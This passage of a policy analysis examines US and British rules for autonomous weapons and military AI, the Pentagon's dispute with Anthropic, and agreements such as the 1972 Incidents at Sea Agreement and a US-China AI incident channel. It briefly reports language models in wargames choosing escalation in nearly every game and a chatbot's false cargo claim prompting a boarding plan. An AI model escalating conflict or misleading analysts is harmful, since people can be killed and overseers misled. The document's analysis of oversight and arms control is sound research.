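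Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that the developers have planned realistic tests. The second approval comes from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They look for evidence that the tests succeeded, that trained operators understand the controls, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or data. Lawyers review the weapon both times.

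Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

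DefenseScoop (2023) described the last three as more defensive. But the exemption for defending uncrewed craft is broader than the one for defending people, because it does not require a sudden or massed attack. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could qualify even if it fired on a slowly approaching patrol vessel. The Pentagon's dictionary defines materiel broadly enough to include ships and aircraft, so the target could have a crew aboard. In the wargames with uncrewed forces, deaths made the players respond more forcefully.

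Exempt weapons still have to pass tests. The directive requires realistic trials of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon against an adaptive enemy, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the waiver clause does not cover testing.

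The directive requires new reviews of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It does not define "substantially", so much depends on the judgment of the officials who manage a weapon whose software changes every few weeks. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review at all. A working group can advise on this, but only when a service or agency asks. The public cannot check the results. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

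### Human judgement and unintended engagements

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary does not define. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias, confirmed that the new text does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

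A commander can therefore exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, without approving each shot. This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing a missile has about a minute, while a staff planning a strike on a fixed site may have days. The disadvantage is that the directive sets no minimum requirement, such as how many seconds an operator must have to intervene. Campaigners want the stronger standard of "meaningful human control".

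The reviews and tests aim above all to prevent an "unintended engagement", which the Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage and fits accidental escalation well, as in the invented example of the frigate's gun and the helicopter.

The directive's definition does not cover inadvertent escalation. If a commander deliberately destroys a radar without knowing that the rival relies on it to detect nuclear attacks, the weapon has hit its intended target, and the engagement counts as a success under the directive.

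The directive never mentions escalation, though it implies some concern about it. Reviewers must match the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, the gravest of which would be war with a nuclear power. The limits on time and area also help contain a malfunction. But the directive doesn't require anyone to record which of a rival's escalation thresholds the weapon might cross, or how the rival would interpret a mistaken shot.

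The directive calls for developers to reduce the risk of failure to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and what is acceptable depends on the setting. A commander in a major war might tolerate two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights, which was the Patriot's record in 2003. In a standoff where nobody has fired, a single mistaken shootdown could start a war. A weapon approved with a major war in mind might therefore need another review before a navy sends it into a standoff, if reviewers regard the standoff as a substantially different environment.

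### How the directive treats six systems

| System | Status in the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile battery in automatic mode, defending a base | Supervised autonomous weapon | No |
| Wingman that attacks only targets its pilot selects | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Wingman that can also select its own targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Unarmed boat that listens for submarines | Outside the directive | No |
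| Headquarters software that proposes targets | Outside the directive | No |
| Chatbot that an analyst uses to write a report | Outside the directive | No |

The Patriot missile battery is exempt because its intended targets in 2003 were missiles, and its two mistaken shootdowns of crewed aircraft would not change that. The testing and training rules would still apply, and they address part of what went wrong. Operators today should learn the limits of the system's autonomy, which Patriot training before 2003 covered poorly. The rules would have done less about the missing codes and the battery's poor communications, which were faults in how the Army deployed it.

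Whether an uncrewed wingman counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its software. If the pilot selects every target, the aircraft needs no senior review. If engineers add a mode that lets it search an area and attack any radar of a certain type when jamming cuts the radio link, it becomes an autonomous weapon and needs both reviews, even if pilots seldom use that mode.

The boat in the invented frigate example is outside the directive because it is unarmed, yet moving it led a rival to send its nuclear-armed submarines to sea. The American underwater drone that China seized in 2016 and the Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 were also unarmed.

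Target-proposing software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to find, identify and rank targets for an operator, so it covers ranking software built into a missile launcher. But the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to exempt the Maven Smart System, although it does the same kind of ranking.

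Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the directive's definition depends on who selects the target, yet officials apply it only to the drone or missile that does the damage. They would close this gap by extending the definition to any "agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also considers the definitions out of date but would update them rather than rewrite them.

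Bondar and Mande's definition would cover software that directs a swarm by itself, but not Maven as American forces used it in Iran, because a commander approved each strike.

Putting all military AI through the senior reviews would be impractical. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so two reviews for each would mean more than 600 reviews, or about one every two working days for five years, not counting updates. It would be more realistic to reserve the senior reviews for weapons and use a lighter check for software that influences the use of force.

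### Faster adoption in 2026

In January 2026 the department announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfect AI. In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish the revision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. In it, the Joint Staff envisages a shift from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it and a person monitors, and warns that future war may require completely autonomous systems.

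This would move some decisions from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's statement is compatible with the chapter if the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it does not supply them. It makes commanders responsible for the effects of their strikes whatever tools they use.

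The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update to the directive on 5 June. The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, a policy for governing AI in national security systems and common methods for testing that AI. The policy and testing methods could eventually cover decision-support software, which the directive leaves out. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is a better basis for regulating the software a staff uses than whether a system selects and engages targets.

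Trump justifies the memorandum by arguing that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with needless bureaucracy while rivals fielded it with little concern for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption, robust and controllable systems, and clear lines of accountability as parts of the same policy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

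Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive on 28 September that shortened approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one.

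Delay can be deadly, as it was when a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in 2024. But the rule requiring a repeat review after a material change works only if officials recognise the change. A counter-drone gun that is safe at a desert base may be dangerous beside an airport, where most of the objects it detects will be harmless.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly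 while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with inexpensive machines.

Accounts differ on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new unified command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent, Trump's re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019.

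A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. A single command could apply a lesson from one drone to all the others, which the services have not always done. But it would be judging weapons that its own leaders were under orders to field quickly, so an independent testing office would be an important check on it.

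The Pentagon's operational testing directorate has shrunk since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the office sets standards for operational tests of these weapons and for the data that services collect after fielding. Its workload is likely to grow. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

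Other checks on military AI are also understaffed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects about the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

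Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the nonbinding guidelines. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because reviewers must verify that there is a monitoring plan before they let an autonomous weapon enter service. Decision-support projects, some of which GAO included, have no such review to catch a missing plan.

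### What Congress has required

Congress has legislated on AI in nuclear decisions only in general terms. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This principle does not address software that advises the president on that decision.

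A Biden administration rule went further, barring agencies from removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The rule accompanied a 2024 memorandum. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinds that memorandum and its "associated guidance", so the rule has probably lapsed. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement.

On conventional weapons, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and artificial intelligence, lists this among the act's notable provisions. The notices will cover weapons that skipped the senior review in an emergency, but not weapons that never needed one. Neither act created an approval process for targeting software.

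### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence bases its rules on the use of AI rather than on the type of weapon. Its Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, took effect in November 2024 and applies to AI across the ministry's work, including targeting software, an unarmed boat with AI on board and a staff's planning program.

The two countries also assign responsibility differently. In the United States, three senior officials must agree before an autonomous weapon can proceed, and a program outside the directive may have no equivalent approver. In the United Kingdom, JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams rate the ethical risk of their system by the likelihood and severity of harm. More senior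 people decide on systems with higher ratings, and the most serious cases can reach ministers.

JSP 936 also requires more documentation for ordinary software than Directive 3000.09 does. Teams have to record what the system is for, the risk assessment and its updates, the data and design choices, and the evidence from testing. If an investigator later asked why a planning program had recommended moving a boat towards a rival's submarines, these records should show what the developers had tested the program for and who had accepted the remaining risk. The developers of an American program outside the directive's scope might keep equally good records, but the directive does not require them to.

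Britain's JSP 936 has its own gaps. It is internal policy, and the ministry judges its own compliance. An analyst who uses a commercial chatbot without telling anyone would escape it in practice, as may have happened with the report on the Chinese ship. The ministry's principles concern people, responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability, so Britain, like the United States, has no separate test for escalation. A team could include war among the harms it assesses but is not required to.

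### When a supplier sets the limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over limits on how the military could use them. The January strategy had called for AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, that the law already set limits, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The June memorandum made the government's position general policy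 by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower than that, because it refers to a repeated pattern of conduct and allows waivers of up to a year.

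Both sides have a reasonable concern about escalation. If a supplier could switch off a headquarters' software during a crisis, the staff might lose track of what the rival was doing. Government control over updates also prevents a company from changing a model's advice without the staff knowing. On the other hand, Anthropic's limit covered a use that the directive permits after review, and the people who set it knew how the model fails.

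A supplier's terms are a weak substitute for public rules. The company may be unable to see how a classified headquarters uses its product, and the government can switch to a competitor with looser terms. Anthropic's two exclusions also would not have applied to most of the cases so far. Staff used Claude within Maven during the Iran war, but people approved the strikes, and an officer who asked a model whether to threaten a nuclear rival would not violate either exclusion.

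## Agreements between states on military AI and incidents

A government's directives and its suppliers' terms restrain only that government's forces, and a rival has no say in them and often cannot read them. The best-tested rules that two rivals have written for each other's crews are in a short naval agreement from 1972.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed one another, cut across each other's bows and pointed guns as they passed. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low near the carrier *Essex*, killing the bomber's crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It is legally binding, and Russia inherited it from the Soviet Union.

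The agreement bans particular acts but does not limit how many ships or weapons either side may have. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on those ships' bridges. Pilots may not fly mock attacks on the ships or perform aerobatics over them. A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, but the agreement sets no minimum distance.

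Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions with flags, lights or sound. The navies also drew up special signals so that captains with no common language can warn each other of manoeuvres. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or a near miss, naval attachés pass on the complaint, and officers from both navies meet every year to review the cases.

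Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious naval incidents between the United States and the Soviet Union fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Relations between the two countries improved in the early 1970s, which may account for some of the fall. But the number stayed low after relations soured again, and the two navies' yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shootdown of a South Korean airliner in 1983. The 1985 meeting was held late because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany.

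The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement does not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 one collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. It applies to the high seas, so it gave little help in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. It also cannot stop a government that wants a confrontation.

The agreement does not use the word "escalation", but it lowers the risk by setting out what a captain must not do, what to signal and where to complain. It is therefore more useful to judge the AI agreements by whether they give similarly specific instructions than by whether they mention escalation.

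### What governments have agreed on military AI

| Text | Joined | Stayed out | Binding | Mentions escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 states by late 2024, led by the United States | China, Russia, India | No | No |
| REAIM summit texts (2023, 2024, 2026) | About 60, then 61, then 35 states | Russia; China in 2024 and 2026; the United States in 2026 | No | Yes, in the 2024 text |
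| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | 161 states in 2024, 163 in 2026 | Russia voted against in 2024 | No | Yes, in the 2024 preamble |
| Planned instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states must agree on it | Not yet open to join | Undecided | Not in the December 2025 draft |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy commits governments to test their systems, train staff to recognise automation bias and keep records that defence personnel can audit. Governments should also be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers decision-support software, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. The first version, from February 2023, included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped it before publishing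 the final text in November.

Every commitment in the declaration concerns a government's handling of its own systems. Good testing might prevent one signatory's uncrewed boat from ramming another's patrol vessel, but if a collision happens, the declaration gives the two crews no signal to use and their governments no designated contact.

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, a general call to action. The 2024 text, agreed in Seoul, was more specific and listed miscalculation and escalation among the risks, but China did not endorse it. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its principles, and that the United States and China did not. No REAIM text has set rules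 for encounters between military forces, such as the frequent ones between US and Chinese forces in the western Pacific.

The General Assembly's resolutions have wider support but no legal force. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 161 states supporting the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the Assembly's First Committee, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A separate resolution of December 2024, which only Russia and North Korea voted against, covered military AI more broadly and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. These votes show that most governments are worried, but they create no procedure for handling a crisis.

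### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. A group of government experts worked for years on what an agreement about autonomous weapons might contain, and adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. At a later meeting, the chair said the group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

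*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), shows those elements as they stood last December. Under the draft, states should limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own, and be able to deactivate it in time. They should also train operators, provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias.

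The draft is based on international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, and contains little about how they can avoid conflict. It requires states to investigate possible violations internally, but not to notify the state whose ship or aircraft an autonomous weapon hit. Its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes programs that propose targets for a person to approve.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In September, Human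 Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. The two counts may not measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence that support grew by a third in two months.

Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates argued through the last night over a few words. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

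Positions did not divide neatly between large and small powers. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, lists China, Iran, and European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding text. China's support may constrain it little. In a 2022 paper, it described the weapons it would ban as ones that nobody can stop after launch and that change their own behaviour through learning, and few armed forces would want such a weapon.

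Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a cluster munitions ban did before their 2008 treaty. That route would avoid a Russian veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a new treaty without them would not regulate their encounters with one another.

### The United States and China

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it is a political statement with no means of checking compliance. Like the principle Congress adopted, it covers only the decision, not the software used to inform it. It does not mention conventional weapons or clashes at sea.

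Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CSIS researchers Jensen and Atalan called for a standing channel between the United States and China on AI incidents in national security, in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Either government could use it to ask whether an alarming signal from the other reflected official policy, a machine's error or manipulation by someone else. They also suggested that each country test any AI used in crisis decisions for a bias towards escalation, which would not require either to share its models or secret data.

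Four months later, on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). After the Washington summit that week, the White House said the two sides had agreed on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November, as *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports.

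Beijing's account put less weight on incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, placed the September talks within consultations on trade and the economy. China's statement after the summit used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The missing details matter more than the difference in names. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House described the channel as a way to de-escalate serious incidents but gave no start date. The White House also did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That is compatible with the White House's account,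 since leaders can announce a channel without signing a text.

In November Bessent told a meeting in the United States that the dialogue had begun and that either side would be able to warn the other promptly. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, also quotes him as hoping to exchange methods for testing models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". On 17 November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the next talks as due, and reported that neither the channel's staff nor the steps after an alert were public. American delegates in Geneva said that week that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3, but the delegates did not describe an agreement.

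VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* does not discuss encounters between warships, and its experts' examples suggest the channel may not be meant for military encounters at all. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident that touched nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

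Separate military talks between the US and China are closer to the 1972 model. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention. China's foreign ministry had announced on 26 September that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of what they agreed.

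The history of these contacts is the main reason for doubt. China suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It also cancelled the regular maritime safety talks, the nearest American–Chinese equivalent of the yearly Soviet–American meetings. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore the hotline, but they used it little. Moscow and Washington kept meeting when relations were bad, whereas Beijing has cut off military contact in protest and could do so again in a crisis, when both sides most need it.

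### An agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, proposed a version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems. Their report *AI and International Stability* (2021), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls it an international autonomous incidents agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave near one another's forces. The report also describes complementary measures, such as marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them and declaring some areas off limits to them.

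Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are self-enforcing, like driving on the right. Once other drivers keep to the right, anyone who keeps to the left mainly endangers himself. Both navies want to avoid a collision, so a rule about which vessel gives way can work like this. A ban on a useful weapon is not self-enforcing, because a state gains an advantage by cheating.

Suppose two navies agreed that every uncrewed boat would show a particular light and turn away from crewed vessels at 1,000 metres. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers that distance in about 65 seconds. If a boat showed the light but did not turn, a patrol captain would know at once that it was broken, hijacked or attacking, and would have about a minute to signal, move away or prepare to fire. Without the rule, the captain might not be able to tell the same approach from ordinary surveillance until the last moment.

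Agreeing on off-limits areas is one of the few proposals aimed at inadvertent escalation. If the two states in the invented frigate example had closed the submarines' waters to uncrewed craft, engineers could have written that boundary into the planning software, and it would not have suggested moving the listening boat there.

A new agreement could also adapt the rule in the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement that the two sides exchange information after incidents. A navy that lost contact with an armed uncrewed boat would tell its rival where the boat was last seen and what it might do. The rival could then keep clear of the boat, or sink it without mistaking its approach for a deliberate attack.

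### Verification, secrecy and ambiguity

Arms control usually depends on inspectors being able to measure something. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable test for AI, because methods of looking inside a neural network do not yet give results that all experts would accept. A government that promised never to let software choose targets could break that promise through an update that satellites could not detect.

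This objection is stronger against limits on software than against rules of behaviour. The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors, since each navy could photograph the other's ships. A captain can see whether an uncrewed boat turned at 1,000 metres without knowing anything about its code. However, past behaviour is a less reliable guide for machines than for crews, because an update can change how every boat in a fleet behaves overnight. The two sides would therefore probably need to meet more than once a year, or give notice of updates that affect how their craft approach others.

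Secrecy is harder to get around. A state that closes an area to uncrewed craft reveals where its submarines probably go. One that reports losing control of a drone under jamming reveals that the jamming worked. An underwater drone that listens for submarines cannot broadcast its position without defeating its purpose, so navies would probably exempt such craft, as they exempted submerged submarines in 1972. The boat in the frigate example might then be outside the agreement too. Triolo similarly thinks the AI-incident channel will last only if both sides trust it with sensitive information.

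Governments also value ambiguity. If a rival knows that a boat always turns away at 1,000 metres, the rival can force it out of an area by sailing at it. A navy may prefer the rival not to know whether the boat will fire. During the Cold War the United States resisted Soviet proposals for fixed distances between ships, partly because they would have made close surveillance difficult. Horowitz and Scharre accept that states will want both predictability and some uncertainty about what their machines will do.

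Marking also has a drawback. Lin-Greenberg's teams were less inclined to use force over a lost drone than over a lost crew, so a light showing that nobody is aboard also marks the craft as a safer target. That could save lives if an angry commander was going to shoot at something anyway, but it could also encourage one who would otherwise have held fire. No experiment has compared marked with unmarked craft.

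Despite these objections, the agreement could still cover surface craft and aircraft that operate openly near a rival's forces in peacetime, where a single collision could do the most political damage. Its rules would have to be few and simple enough for a navy to follow without losing much of military value. The 1972 agreement also restricted behaviour that had little military value, such as pointing guns at passing ships.

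### If the Chinese ship had been boarded

In spring 2026, a chatbot's false claim led to a plan to board a Chinese merchant ship. Every vessel and aircraft in the plan had people aboard, as far as press accounts show, and people would have decided whether to shoot. The Geneva talks, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and an agreement on autonomous systems would therefore have had no effect.

The Political Declaration might have helped earlier. Its commitments on training and auditable records apply to decision-support software, and an intelligence office that took them seriously would have required the analyst to disclose that a chatbot had drafted the report. But the United States had endorsed the declaration years before, and the report still circulated without that disclosure.

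Even if an AI-incident channel had existed that spring, officials would have had no AI incident to disclose until they looked into the basis of the analyst's report. If the boarding had already begun, the channel would have become useful after a search turned up ordinary goods. An American official could then have told Beijing within hours that the intelligence was wrong and how the error arose, but would have needed permission to describe a secret report and an embarrassing failure.

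If a Chinese warship had come to the merchant ship's aid, existing rules could have kept the two captains from misreading a manoeuvre, but they would not have settled whether the Americans had any right to be on the ship. The US and Chinese navies both endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014, and that year the two defence ministries also agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Both texts are non-binding. They give officers standard signals and discourage them from aiming weapons at each other.

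A call to Beijing before the boarding would have helped most. American officials could have said what they suspected and asked for an inspection in a neutral port, as China accepted for the *Yinhe* in 1993. A Chinese denial alone would probably not have convinced them, but preparing for a joint inspection would have taken days, and someone would have had to assemble the evidence to show the Chinese side. That would have sent officials back to the manifest, where the mistake was. But the call would also have given up surprise, and a warned crew could have thrown real nuclear parts overboard. A commander who believed the report might therefore have refused to make the call, even with a working hotline.

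## What the cases share, and how planners and regulators can watch for escalation

In every real incident in this table, somebody was in a position to stop what followed, and in three of them somebody did.

| Case | The machine's part | The people's part | What failed | What stopped it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Satellites reported five missile launches | Petrov reported a malfunction | The satellites' sensors | Petrov's doubts | Fair; much of it is his own account |
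| The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis tracked the airliner accurately | The crew took it for an attacking fighter and fired | The crew's reading of the display | Nothing; 290 people died | Strong on events, disputed on causes |
| The British Tornado, 2003 | Software labelled it an anti-radiation missile | The crew queried it, got no answer and fired | Classification, then identification | Nothing; two people died | Strong; an official British inquiry |
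| The Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Radars showed a missile that did not exist, and a launcher probably fired by itself | An officer ordered launchers to ready | The standby safeguard | Nothing; one person died | Fair; accounts of the launch differ |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | A US drone flew near Iran | Iran shot it down, and the US prepared strikes | Agreement on whose airspace it was in | Trump cancelled the strikes | Strong on events; motives rest on Trump's own statements |
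| The school in Minab, 2026 | Maven ranked targets; its role in choosing the school is unknown | Staff reviewed the site and a commander approved the strike | The target database | Nothing; more than 150 people died | Fair; anonymous officials and no published inquiry |
| The Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | An analyst sent out the report, and commanders planned a boarding | Disclosure and checking of the source | A late check by officials | Limited; one news investigation |
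| RAND's East Asian game | Imaginary autonomous systems acted at machine speed | Players chose how much autonomy to allow | The players' control of the pace | Players could not manage it | Weak; one game, no comparison group |
| Lin-Greenberg's drone games | An unarmed drone was the victim | Teams chose a response | Restraint, when a crew died | Losing only a drone led to no strikes | Fair; seven games and a survey of 158 officers |
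| West Point cadets | An AI gave advice, often wrong | Cadets kept or changed their answers | Cadets followed 8.3% of wrong advice | Their own judgement, in most rounds | Good for that task, weak for combat |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Language models chose every move | None | Restraint, especially under deadlines | Nothing, in 20 of 21 games | Good for those rules, weak for governments |

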